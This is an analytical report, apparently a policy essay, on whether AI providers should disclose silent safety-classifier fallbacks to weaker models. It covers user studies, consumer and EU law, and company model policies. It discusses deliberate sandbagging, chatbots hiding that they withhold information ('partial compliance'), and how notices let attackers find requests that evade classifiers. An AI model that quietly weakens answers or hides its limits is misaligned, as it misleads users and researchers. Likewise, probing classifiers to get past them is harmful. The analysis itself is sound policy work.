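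Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, studied 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Over three weeks, members read invented exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors had written some of the replies and GPT-3.5 had drafted the others. The researchers also randomly varied whether a reply was labeled as written by a human, labeled as written by AI or left unlabeled, and some of the labels were false.

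Members rated the AI-drafted replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale, and 0.43 points higher for making them feel cared for. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with no label and 0.13 points compared with a human label. Readers were satisfied with 78% of replies labeled as AI, 81% of unlabeled replies, and 82% of replies labeled as human. The researchers found no sign that a label's effect depended on whether it was true or how serious the topic was.

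Adding the two effects suggests that patients would be about 0.2 points happier with an openly labeled AI reply than with an unlabeled reply from a doctor. A provider shouldn't expect the same result from a fallback notice, because the label in the Duke study disclosed a tool that had improved the reply, whereas a fallback notice discloses that the user got a weaker model than the one she chose.

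Cavalier and colleagues inferred patients' preferences from their satisfaction and didn't ask whether they wanted to know who had written a reply. A patient can be happier not knowing and still believe she has a right to know. The researchers still recommended disclosure, arguing that the loss of satisfaction was small and that patients are entitled to know the source of information about their care. The survey supports the first reason, but satisfaction scores can't test the second, which is an ethical judgment.

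In a follow-up, 893 members ranked five ways of disclosing AI use. A third ranked the shortest first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That wording presents the doctor as the author, which would mislead patients if AI had drafted the message and the doctor had barely changed it. A provider that chose its fallback notice by popularity could also mislead users, because people may like a notice that tells them little.

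### When a chatbot holds something back

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) came close to testing silent degradation in *Let Them Down Easy!*, a study of refusals. They recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight chatbot replies to fairly ordinary questions, such as how vaccines work or how companies prevent network intrusions. Each question came with an innocent or malicious motive for the participant to imagine.

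The chatbot either answered fully or limited its reply in one of four ways. It could refuse flatly, refuse with an explanation, or decline and redirect the user to safer information. The fourth way, which the researchers called partial compliance, was to give a deliberately vague reply that seemed cooperative and didn't reveal that anything was being withheld. The averages below are on seven-point scales and are calculated from the researchers' regression.

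| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Frustration | Apparent transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.49 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.28 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.24 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

Participants rated replies that hid their limits about as transparent as refusals that stated and explained a limit. These ratings measured how transparent the chatbot seemed in deciding what to disclose, and a smooth, vague reply evidently gives a good impression. Participants did notice that something was missing, since they rated partial compliance 1.34 points below a full answer for doing what they asked. They rated explained refusals 3.39 points below a full answer.

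Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance to keep users safe without frustrating them. But their participants never had to use the answers, so omissions didn't harm them. The student with the viral shell could waste months on a deliberately vague suggestion. Zheng and colleagues also found that nine existing models rarely used partial compliance, and that reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked it last. If a company instead trained its model on ratings like these participants', it would reward the model for concealing its limits.

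Redirection resembles an announced fallback, because the chatbot admits that it won't answer and offers something else. It scored 1.33 points lower for satisfaction than partial compliance. Some of that difference may be due to the admission. But redirection also changes the topic, while the vague replies used for partial compliance stayed on the user's question, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Comparing the same partial answer with and without an admission would have separated them.

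These results support fallback over refusal. Satisfaction was about two points higher for partial compliance than for a flat refusal, which is a third of the scale's range. The AI label in the Duke study changed satisfaction by only 2% to 3% of that study's scale. The comparison is rough because the participants and tasks were different, but users probably care much more about getting a useful answer than about whether it comes with a notice.

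### How much explanation helps

A notice can state only that a switch happened, or it can also explain why. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested levels of explanation in an online course whose students graded each other's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh or lenient graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to see one sentence giving their grade, the grade with an explanation of the adjustment, or the grade with that explanation and the individual marks behind the grade.

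Students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The table shows the average of these ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. A grade counted as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the grade the student had given her own essay.

| What students saw | Grade roughly as expected | Grade lower than expected |
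|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, explanation and individual marks | 3.89 | 2.77 |

When students saw only their grade, the disappointed ones trusted the system much less than the others did. Explaining the grading procedure removed this gap, but showing the individual marks as well brought it back. Kizilcec concluded that designers should explain the procedure without overloading people. That advice suits fallback, since most users who see a notice are disappointed.

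But the groups were small, averaging about 17 students each. Both differences also contributed to closing the gap. With the explanation, trust was 0.70 points higher among disappointed students and 0.48 points lower among those who got what they expected. If the second difference is real, explaining a procedure to people who have no complaint can reduce their trust.

Kizilcec's measure also leaves out calibration, or whether students' trust was warranted. In the explanation, students read that the adjustment made grades fairer, but they needed the individual marks to check their own. A student who saw that one harsh grader had lowered her grade might have been right to trust the result less. A provider that wanted to help users catch mistakes, not just reassure them, would give a general explanation and also identify the passage or file that triggered the classifier, if it could do so without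 helping attackers.

Some readers want more detail about the use of AI even when it makes them more wary. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure, or a detailed one on 40 participants. Not every disclosure reduced trust, and the paper describes a trade-off between readers' trust in AI-assisted news and their desire for more transparency. A short notice with a link to the details would let users choose how much to read.

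### Removed posts on Reddit

When volunteer moderators remove a Reddit post, the site doesn't automatically tell the author, who can still see it on their own profile. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 users a few hours after each had a post removed. About 42% hadn't noticed the removal until the researchers contacted them.

Only 24% of the users agreed that the removal was fair, and 60% disagreed. In written comments, 37% said they didn't understand the reason. Some came up with their own theories of how moderation worked, much as ChatGPT users argued over whether OpenAI was rerouting them to save money.

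Users who received an explanation were more likely to call the removal fair (a standardized coefficient of 0.384, where 0 means no relationship) and slightly more likely to say they would post again (0.088). Explanations helped most when they contained new information. Whether users thought a person or a bot had sent the explanation made no detectable difference. Users who had noticed the removal themselves also considered it fairer than those who learned of it from the researchers. This fits the finding that exposure by a third party does the most damage, although a researcher's survey is an unusual way to learn of a removal.

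In the same survey, users who said they had read a community's rules just before posting were less likely to consider the removal of their post fair (−0.314), while those who found the rules clear were more likely to (0.170). Someone who has read the rules and believes she followed them has more reason to feel wronged. A provider that relies on its documentation to inform users could provoke the same reaction in its most careful users.

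None of these relationships proves that explanations make people feel better, because moderators decide when to explain, and those who do may also make fairer decisions. Larger datasets don't remove this problem. *Who, Why, and How* links moderation by bots to higher compliance across 11.8 million moderation events, but bots may handle the most clear-cut violations. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) used 85.5 million posts to study people who merely witnessed explanations, but had to rely on statistical methods because nobody had assigned the explanations at random. Field studies like these capture real losses and behaviour, but they can rarely separate the effect of the notice from the effects of everything that came with it.

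### Silent and announced failures in automated cars

*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) compared a silent failure with an obvious one in a driving simulator. Thirty-seven people worked on a word-search puzzle while the car drove itself along a motorway. In one drive, the car's turn signals failed to come on as it overtook another vehicle, and the driver got no warning. In another, a ransomware message appeared on the screen as the car pulled out, addressing the driver by name and demanding £200 in Bitcoin.

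Trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the drives, but people's behaviour did change. After the silent failure, 32 people went back to their puzzle, compared with 24 after the message. Six people took the wheel after the silent failure and nine after the message, though that difference could be chance.

It's less clear that the change was for the better. Participants were more relaxed about missing turn signals, which can endanger other drivers, than about the message, which didn't affect how the car drove. Still, it's reasonable to distrust a hacked car. One person took control after the message and crashed within about four seconds. An alarming notice can make people act quickly without helping them act well, which is a reason for a fallback notice to state what changed and what the user can do about it.

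Payre and colleagues' experiment can't isolate the effect of announcing a failure, because the announced and unannounced failures were different. A cleaner test would disable the turn signals in both drives and warn the driver in only one.

In the simulated drives reported in *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), drivers' trust dropped immediately after an automation failure and then fully recovered. They watched the system more closely when the failure began and less closely as soon as it ended. If users treat models the same way, a single policy notice won't keep them alert for months. An event notice would suit them better, because they need to take extra care with only one reply.

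### Whether more information improves people's judgment

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) gives reason to doubt that users could spot a switch to a weaker model from the replies alone, so they may need notices. Participants read a chatbot's instructions and predicted how it would score on several kinds of behaviour. Their predictions were poor, and became worse after a ten-minute conversation with the chatbot. Predictions improved when participants saw a display of signals from inside the model, and improved more when the display followed the whole conversation instead of a single turn. This is direct evidence that extra information can improve calibration, although participants were predicting behaviour, not deciding whether an answer was correct.

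*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in a chatbot's advice. At the end, researchers debriefed all participants and asked them to rate the advice again. The 238 people who had used the interface rated the advice as less accurate (3.15 against 3.93) and less helpful (3.29 against 4.09) than the 250 who had not. They also intended to rely on it less (2.81 against 3.63), a difference of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small to moderate. If the advice was manipulative, the lower ratings and lower reliance were both desirable.

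Learning the truth in the debriefing lowered intended reliance in both groups, by 0.61 points among people without the interface and 0.42 among those with it. The gap between the groups shrank by only about a fifth, from an estimated 1.0 points to about 0.8, and even that change could be due to chance. The interface group had also received more detailed information, so timing may not fully explain the gap. Still, it would be risky for a provider to assume that telling users later works as well as telling them immediately.

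Lower trust doesn't always change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links the claims in an AI's answers about research papers to the supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary version (by 0.44 standard deviations), but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on the answers. Several participants made few edits because time was short. With so few participants, the study would also probably have missed a change in reliance smaller than about half a standard deviation. A user on a deadline may likewise believe a fallback notice and still paste in the answer.

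Knowing which model is answering can also help people adapt how they phrase requests. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Each person's phrasing had settled into a pattern with GPT-3.5, then became more varied in the first sessions with GPT-4. These users had chosen to switch. Someone whose model changes without notice has no reason to experiment and may blame her own wording for a poor reply.

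The complaints about ChatGPT's routing in September 2025 can't show how much a notice would have helped. Users were also losing a model they were attached to and couldn't refuse the change, so a notice probably wouldn't have prevented all of the anger.

### What repeated notices teach users

Most of these experiments exposed people to a notice or failure only a few times, but users of a real product may see the same notice every day. Hospital staff who constantly hear harmless alarms become slower to respond, a problem known as alarm fatigue, and users could become less responsive to fallback notices in the same way.

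Laboratory studies may also overestimate how vigilant people are. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that participants can get better at responding to failures when they encounter the same few repeatedly. Chatbot users don't get this practice, because they seldom find out which replies contained a mistake.

Even when a weaker model did answer, a fallback notice can seem like a false alarm, because the user cares whether the answer is wrong and most of the time it won't be. If the weaker model is wrong 15% of the time, a user who carefully checks her first five flagged answers has a 44% chance of finding no mistakes. After ten, the chance is still 20%. She could easily conclude that the notice means nothing and stop checking, even though checking was worthwhile at the costs used earlier.

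She would take a long time to discover her mistake from experience. To tell an error rate of 15% from one of 5% with reasonable confidence, she would have to check about 140 answers from each model. The provider can make that comparison far more easily than any user, which is another reason to put the error rate in the notice.

Notices on easy questions make the problem worse. Suppose 90% of the notices a user sees are on simple questions, where the weaker model is wrong 2% of the time, and 10% are on hard ones, where it is wrong 30% of the time. She would find mistakes in fewer than 5% of flagged answers. Checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 8%, so the average would justify ignoring the notices, even though the error rate on hard questions is far above that threshold. When Fable 5 first came out, nearly half of the ordinary health questions in one test triggered a fallback,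 and users who saw those notices had little reason to take later ones seriously.

A provider can reduce this fatigue by flagging fewer harmless questions, which makes the remaining notices more informative. It can also vary their prominence, using a small label with the model's name for simple questions and interrupting the user only for tasks on which the substitute is known to do much worse. A user like the disease modeller whose sessions fell back even after "hello!" soon learns nothing new from a message on every reply. It would help her more to be told once, clearly, that her account or stored history keeps triggering the classifier, and to be given a way to fix it.

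## What laws and published model policies require

No legislature appears to have written a law with model switching in mind, but a user who discovers a hidden switch may still have a legal complaint, because consumer law requires sellers to describe their products honestly and deliver what they sold. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published documents on how their models should behave, but these are voluntary and the companies can rewrite them at any time.

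### The American test for deception

US law prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. Under the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions. First, the seller says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead. Second, it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. If the seller is addressing a particular group, the FTC asks what a reasonable member of that group would think. Third, the point is material, which the FTC (2016) restated to mean that it would probably affect what consumers do or decide about a product. The seller need not have intended to deceive anyone.

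Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and picks a named model from a menu. If a weaker model answers while the menu still shows her choice, the first part of the test looks easy to meet, because the menu in effect states which model is answering. The provider might reply that its documentation describes the practice. But under the policy statement, fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading impression, and misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is sufficient. The switch is probably material too, since subscribers often pay for access to the better model.

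Fable 5's hidden safeguard is a harder case because the label was accurate, so a complaint would have to rest on what Anthropic left out. To decide whether an omission is deceptive, the FTC asks whether what the seller did say creates a false impression without the missing fact. Selling access to a company's most capable public model arguably implies that the model will answer as well as it can. Anthropic could point to the warning in its system card, but the fine-print problem applies there too.

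The test has no exception for good motives, so a provider can't defend a misleading label by showing that the switch stopped an attacker. The test also doesn't always require the provider to notify the user when a switch happens. A prominent statement before purchase might be enough, if nothing the user sees later contradicts it.

### Complaints so far

Individuals can't sue under the federal ban, so subscribers have turned to other laws. In June 2026, two users of Perplexity, an AI search company, filed a proposed class action in federal court in California. The Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* reports their allegation that the company sharply reduced access to its Deep Research feature on the $20 plan and sent queries through less capable models without adequate disclosure. *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*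 (Konnath, 2026) reports their claim that the cuts came partway through fixed-term contracts. The allegations concern reduced benefits, not safety, but the legal question would be much the same if Perplexity had switched models because of risk.

A case against Anthropic from the same week is less relevant because it concerns usage limits rather than which model answers. Mealey's *Man Claims Anthropic’s Upgraded Subscriptions Don’t Provide Advertised Access* (2026) describes a claim under California's unfair competition law that the higher Claude tiers provide far less use than advertised.

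The closest thing to a complaint about safety routing itself comes from Lex (2025), a user who examined ChatGPT's router in September 2025. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* argues that OpenAI delivered a different product from the one users had selected, which might be deceptive under Australian consumer law. Lex's best evidence is a pair of requests to shorten a reply. The plain request stayed on the chosen model, while one that began with praise and used the chatbot's nickname went to the safety model. If the router did react to praise, OpenAI's policy notice was inaccurate, because it covered only acute distress, and it would be a poor defence against a charge of deception. However, Lex's data came from only 48 exchanges, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the argument.

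### European rules on omissions and changed services

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading omissions. A trader breaks it by leaving out information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information or giving it too late also counts. The decisions covered include whether to keep a product, so the rule applies again each time a monthly subscription renews. A biology student who triggers a classifier every day clearly needs to know about fallback, because she might cancel, while a user who never triggers one may not.

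A second law, the Digital Content Directive, covers changes to a service after the consumer has signed up. The trader may change the service only if the contract gives a valid reason for the change, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the trader explains the change clearly. If the change does more than minor harm to the consumer's use of the service, the trader must also tell her reasonably far in advance. She can then cancel free of charge within 30 days, unless she can keep the unchanged version at no extra cost.

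How this applies to fallback depends on whether the user subscribed before or after it was introduced. Fable 5 had visible biology fallback from launch, so anyone who subscribed afterwards bought a service that included it. ChatGPT's users were already paying when OpenAI introduced its emotional router, so the router looks more like a change to the service. A programmer who subscribed in June could argue the same about the stricter cybersecurity classifier Anthropic introduced in July. It is less clear whether rerouting one request under an existing policy counts as a change. If it doesn't, the programmer could still argue that the service doesn't match its description and ask for a price reduction. An anonymous *EU/EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* gives ChatGPT subscribers a template for a similar demand, asking OpenAI to restore GPT-4o or refund part of the fee, though it concerns the model's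 retirement and not routing.

Both directives protect only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. A virologist who uses the model at work usually doesn't qualify, so the people who lose most from fallback may have to rely on the terms of their employer's contract.

### The Amsterdam ruling against X

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a full right to be told. It applies to hosting services, such as social networks, which store information for their users. When a hosting service restricts a user because her content is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must give her a clear and specific statement of reasons. The duty covers removed posts, reduced visibility, withheld payments, and full or partial suspension of the service or account. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the rule or law relied on, any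 use of automated tools, and how to challenge the decision.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic with a paid account on X, tested the article in court. In October 2023, other users told him they could no longer find his account. An automated system for detecting child abuse material had reacted to his post criticising an EU proposal to scan private messages for such material. X had then removed him from its search results and suggestions, and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him. X answered his questions with a standard email. Three months later, during the case, its lawyers confirmed the restriction, which X had lifted after deciding the post broke no rules.

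The Amsterdam District Court (2024) found that X had breached Article 17. The standard email did not mention any restriction, and even the lawyers' letter did not say how to challenge the decision. X argued that it handles too many posts to be expected to explain every such measure. The court replied that X had offered no evidence for this, and that the law requires more of large platforms. It still refused to formally declare the breach, because Mekić by then knew the reasons and had not claimed that X's failure to explain had harmed him.

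Leerssen (2024) points out in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that a platform must give its reasons without waiting for the user to ask. He also addresses the worry that an explanation can teach spammers and criminals how to evade the system. Article 17 of the DSA has narrow exceptions for high-volume deceptive advertising and some law-enforcement orders, but no general exemption for security.

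### Why Article 17 may not reach a chatbot

A chatbot provider can argue in several ways that it owes no such statement. The first argument is that a chatbot mainly generates text, whereas a hosting service stores what users give it. This isn't conclusive, because ChatGPT and Claude do keep users' conversations. A public link to a shared conversation looks much more like hosting, so a company that blocked one would find it harder to argue that the article doesn't apply.

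Even if the chatbot is a hosting service, fallback to a weaker model changes the reply a user gets without hiding her words from anyone. She would have to argue that losing the strong model is a "partial suspension" of the service, which is possible but untested.

The biggest obstacle is that Article 17 covers restrictions imposed because a user's content is illegal or violates the provider's terms. Many flagged requests, such as dual-use biology questions, are neither illegal nor against the terms. The article could therefore give more rights to a user accused of breaking the provider's rules than to a student who followed them.

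### What the rest of the ruling could mean for AI subscribers

The ruling on X's contract terms may matter more to AI users, because it didn't depend on X being a social network. The terms let X change or stop paid features at any time, with or without notice. The court held them unfair under another EU directive and refused to let X rely on them. It accepted that fighting child abuse material is important, but held that this couldn't justify withholding a paid service from a user wrongly flagged for posting it.

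An AI provider could argue that its case differs from X's, because X admitted that its system had misfired, whereas Anthropic's classifier flags dual-use biology by design. If the contract had clearly disclosed this, the student would have received what she agreed to buy.

The court awarded Mekić $1.87, about six days of his subscription. Damages for fallback could be even smaller. If a subscriber pays $20 a month, a provider secretly reroutes 2% of her requests, and each weak answer is worth 30% less, she loses 12 cents a month. Nobody would sue over that alone, but a million such subscribers would lose $120,000 a month, which is why class actions and regulators matter.

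Mekić brought a separate case under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which gives people rights over fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court ordered X to explain the factors behind the automated decision and give insight into its "reputation scores", or pay €4,000 for each day of delay. The GDPR also lets people contest such a decision and have a human review it. It applies to chatbots as well as social networks, but one weaker answer is unlikely to count as a significant effect. A security researcher who loses access to a model for a week, or whose whole account is rerouted, would have a better argument. Leerssen mentions a Belgian politician who won more than €27,000 from Meta over undisclosed restrictions, under the same part of the GDPR.

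### Laws that require notice of AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, by the first interaction at the latest, unless it is obvious. This duty doesn't cover which model is answering, so it doesn't require a provider to tell a person who chose GPT-4o that GPT-5 answered instead.

The article's other duties don't require companies to tell users about rerouting either. They cover the marking of AI-generated content, the labeling of deepfakes and some published text, and notice to people exposed to emotion-recognition systems. The Act defines those systems as ones that infer feelings from biometric data, such as faces or voices, so the definition excludes a router that reads typed messages, such as ChatGPT's router for emotional messages. Another article requires companies that make general-purpose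 models to document the models' capabilities and limits for businesses that build on them, but not for ordinary users.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, imposes a stricter notice duty. When a clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information, each letter or email must begin with a disclaimer that AI generated it. In an online chat, the disclaimer must stay visible throughout. The message must also explain how to reach a human. Appointment reminders and bills are exempt, as is any message that a licensed provider has read and reviewed.

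That last exemption lets clinics either tell the patient that AI wrote the message or have a qualified person take responsibility for the text. A patient can therefore receive a message drafted almost entirely by AI without learning of it, and the law doesn't specify how careful the review must be. A provider rerouting thousands of requests an hour could hardly use a similar exemption, because nobody reads the replies before they go out. Like Article 50, AB 3030 is about whether AI wrote the message, so a clinic that quietly switched to a cheaper model would not need to update its disclaimer.

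The table shows what each law would require for a fallback, assuming that the law applies to the case at all.

| Law | Policy notice | Event notice | Reason | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC deception test | Often enough if prominent | Only if silence would mislead | No | No |
| EU ban on misleading omissions | Often enough if clear and timely | Only if silence would mislead | No | No |
| EU rules on changed services | Yes | For each lasting change, not each request | Yes, in the contract | No, but sometimes a right to cancel |
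| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Not enough | Yes | Yes | Must explain how to challenge |
| GDPR, for significant automated decisions | Yes | No | Yes, on request | Yes, with human review |
| AI Act, Article 50 | No | Only that the user is dealing with AI | No | No |
| AB 3030 | No | Only that AI wrote the message | No | No, but a human contact |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

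The companies' own documents go further than most of these laws on disclosing when a model gives less than its best. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models. It says that if Claude helps with all or part of a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It forbids "deceptively sandbagging", which means giving a deliberately worse answer while implying that it is Claude's best. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* and calls it a good rule for people too. Claude should be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector", but it may keep its reasons to itself, so in effect the user gets notice without a right to a reason or an appeal.

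OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it last revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August revision had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

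A model that followed either document would not present a weakened answer as its best work. Anthropic's text explicitly addresses deliberate underperformance, while OpenAI's value covers it more generally, since a model that conceals how hard it tried isn't being truthful about what it does.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI has measured compliance at 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. By that measure, the disputed router of September 2025 moved people to models that complied more often. But the figures measure what a model writes, and a user can still get an honest reply from a model they didn't choose.

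### Do the policies bind the systems around the model?

Both documents mainly address the model, but safety routing happens largely outside it. If a classifier routes a request to Opus 5 and Opus 5 answers as well as it can, the model breaks no rule, even if nobody tells the user about the switch. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes the models the constitution covers as Claude's mainline, general-purpose models, which are a different kind of system from a classifier that only produces a risk score.

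Fable 5's hidden safeguard exposed the same gap. If Anthropic weakened an answer by steering the model's internal activity, Fable 5 hadn't decided to hold back and may not have known it was doing so, but the user still received the kind of answer the constitution forbids Claude to give. A hidden instruction would be different, because the model can read it and would have to choose between obeying it and being open with the user.

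OpenAI has come closer to binding itself. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), the company promised further transparency whenever it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for example through system messages, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The promise applies to OpenAI's own consumer products, and the company encourages but doesn't require developers who build on its models to do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found no change to the red-line principles, which contain this promise. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also presents some of the Spec's commitments as limits on how the company trains and deploys its models.

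OpenAI's promise may not cover replacing one model with another, since that may not count as adapting a model's behaviour. OpenAI also doesn't say when or how it would tell people, so a line in a system card might be enough. Anthropic promises to be open, in system cards for instance, about ways Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions. That covers training that didn't work as planned, but not a deliberate restriction, because the company intended it.

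A voluntary policy can have legal consequences. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, and it could apply the same reasoning to a company that told customers its model never secretly holds back and then weakened the model. Such a case would be easier to win if the promise appeared on the page where people subscribe. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude to read, and warns in it that Claude may fall short, so a subscriber would have trouble showing that she relied on it.

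## The arguments for and against telling users

Few laws clearly require providers to tell users about each fallback, so for now providers mostly decide for themselves. Anthropic hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, partly to spare harmless users, and later apologised for hiding it.

### Relying on an answer from an unknown model

The most practical argument for disclosure concerns what users do with an answer.

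1. How carefully a user should check an answer depends on how likely it is to be wrong.
2. On some flagged requests, the weaker model is much more likely to be wrong.
3. Users often can't tell from a reply which model wrote it.
4. Users who don't know about a fallback will therefore sometimes trust an answer they should have checked.

A provider could reply that the weaker model is usually good enough. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) was using Fable 5 to check the math in a machine-learning paper when Opus 4.8 took over. The commenter thought its work was high quality and wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. If the commenter was right about the quality, the notice made no practical difference.

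A provider that wants to announce only the switches that matter doesn't have all the information it needs to identify them. It can measure how much worse the weaker model is at a kind of question, but only the user knows whether she is just curious or about to spend six months on an experiment.

### Paying for a named model

People choose a model by name, and better ones cost more. Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. If another model answers, or the chosen one gives a deliberately weakened answer, the buyer hasn't received what she ordered, and sellers normally disclose substitutions. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers worried they had spent money on a model that didn't do what they expected.

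Anthropic could answer that anyone who buys Fable 5 is buying the strong model together with its safeguards. Another commenter on the essay suggested that a name such as "Claude Mythos-early-limited" might have made people happy to get the model early. On this view, a clear policy notice before purchase is enough.

That is a fair defence of restrictions that buyers can easily find, but it doesn't cover Fable 5's hidden safeguard. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed three restricted areas (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation) and promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". The fourth area, frontier AI development, appeared only in the system card. A buyer who relied on the announcement had good reason to expect a notice whenever a safeguard affected her answer.

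### Research and benchmarks

A researcher who tests a model needs to know what she tested. Suppose a model would solve 80% of her tasks and its rival 77%. If a hidden safeguard fires on a tenth of the tasks and cuts the success rate on those to 40%, the model's overall score falls to 76%, and she wrongly ranks it below its rival. She can't correct the mistake because she doesn't know which tasks to exclude.

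Developers made this complaint in replies to Anthropic's June statement, which frb1's post *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces in full. One wrote that silent swaps had made it impossible to benchmark their workflows. Another welcomed being able to filter results by the model that had served each prompt.

The safeguard affected too little traffic to distort most tests, but it worried people who study how AI systems are built. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the author's friends in AI safety research were very hesitant to use Fable 5, and almost none of them could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard.

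Hidden weakening also interferes with safety research that tests whether models deliberately underperform, because a hidden safeguard produces the same symptoms. A team that caught Fable 5 underperforming couldn't have told whether the model was at fault or Anthropic had weakened it on purpose. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI".

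Still, an accurate log of which model answered and whether a safeguard altered the reply would be enough for researchers, even if it arrived a day later. They don't need a message on the screen while they work.

### Appealing against a hidden mistake

Users whose harmless questions trigger a flag are usually best placed to spot the false positive, but they can't report a flag they can't see. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that complaints have helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise, and that hiding the flags would remove this information and much of the incentive to improve. A hidden safeguard could also spread to new topics unnoticed, because users who saw the model getting worse wouldn't know why.

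When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it asked people to report mistaken fallbacks. According to frb1, it told Claude Code users to run a feedback command, app users to give the fallback a thumbs-down, and developers to submit an appeal form.

A provider might say that its own reviewers can find mistakes by sampling flagged requests. This would probably estimate the error rate better than complaints do, since most users don't complain and attackers can complain too. But the reviewers would apply the provider's own definition of a mistake, under which it was correct to flag the student's question about the viral shell. She can dispute that definition only if she knows her question was flagged.

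If a safeguard really had to stay hidden, an independent auditor could examine the flags on users' behalf. When the essay's author asked Fable 5 about the policy, its answer called for such audits, although the model had first searched the web and probably read articles criticising Anthropic.

### Commercial interest under the name of safety

A restriction on building rival AI models may protect the public from careless developers, but it also protects the company that imposes it, whether or not the rivals are careless. Outsiders can't observe the company's motive, but unless the company hides the restriction, they can see whom it affects and how often. Secrecy therefore makes it easier to pass off a commercial restriction as a safety measure.

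Lambert suspected Anthropic of doing this. He accepted the visible cybersecurity and biology filters as frustrating but within the company's rights, and asked why AI research didn't get the same kind of classifier. He concluded that Anthropic had mixed reasonable safety policies with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". Goldman notes that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing.

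Anthropic said it worried about speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It also described the restriction in its own system card, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were trying to conceal a commercial motive. Disclosing the restriction also doesn't change who benefits from it.

Disclosure gives critics something definite to argue about. Developers whose requests trigger this safeguard now receive the category "frontier_llm". Anthropic explains in its documentation that the category covers help with competing AI models, which is "restricted under Anthropic's commercial terms". A customer who reads that can see the reason is at least partly commercial.

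### What an attacker learns from a notice

The main security argument against event notices is simple.

1. Attackers look for requests that get past a classifier.
2. When they see a notice, they know that an attempt has failed.
3. The sooner they know this, the sooner they will find a request that succeeds.
4. Notices therefore make a classifier easier to get past.

An attacker learns most from a notice when the reply itself gives little sign that the model was switched. A refusal, or an answer from an obviously weaker model, reveals that the check fired just as clearly as a notice does.

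Information theory gives a rough measure of how much an attacker learns from notices. If half of his requests trigger the classifier, a notice each time it happens gives him an average of one bit of information per request. Without notices, he has to guess from the replies, and he learns less the more often he guesses wrong.

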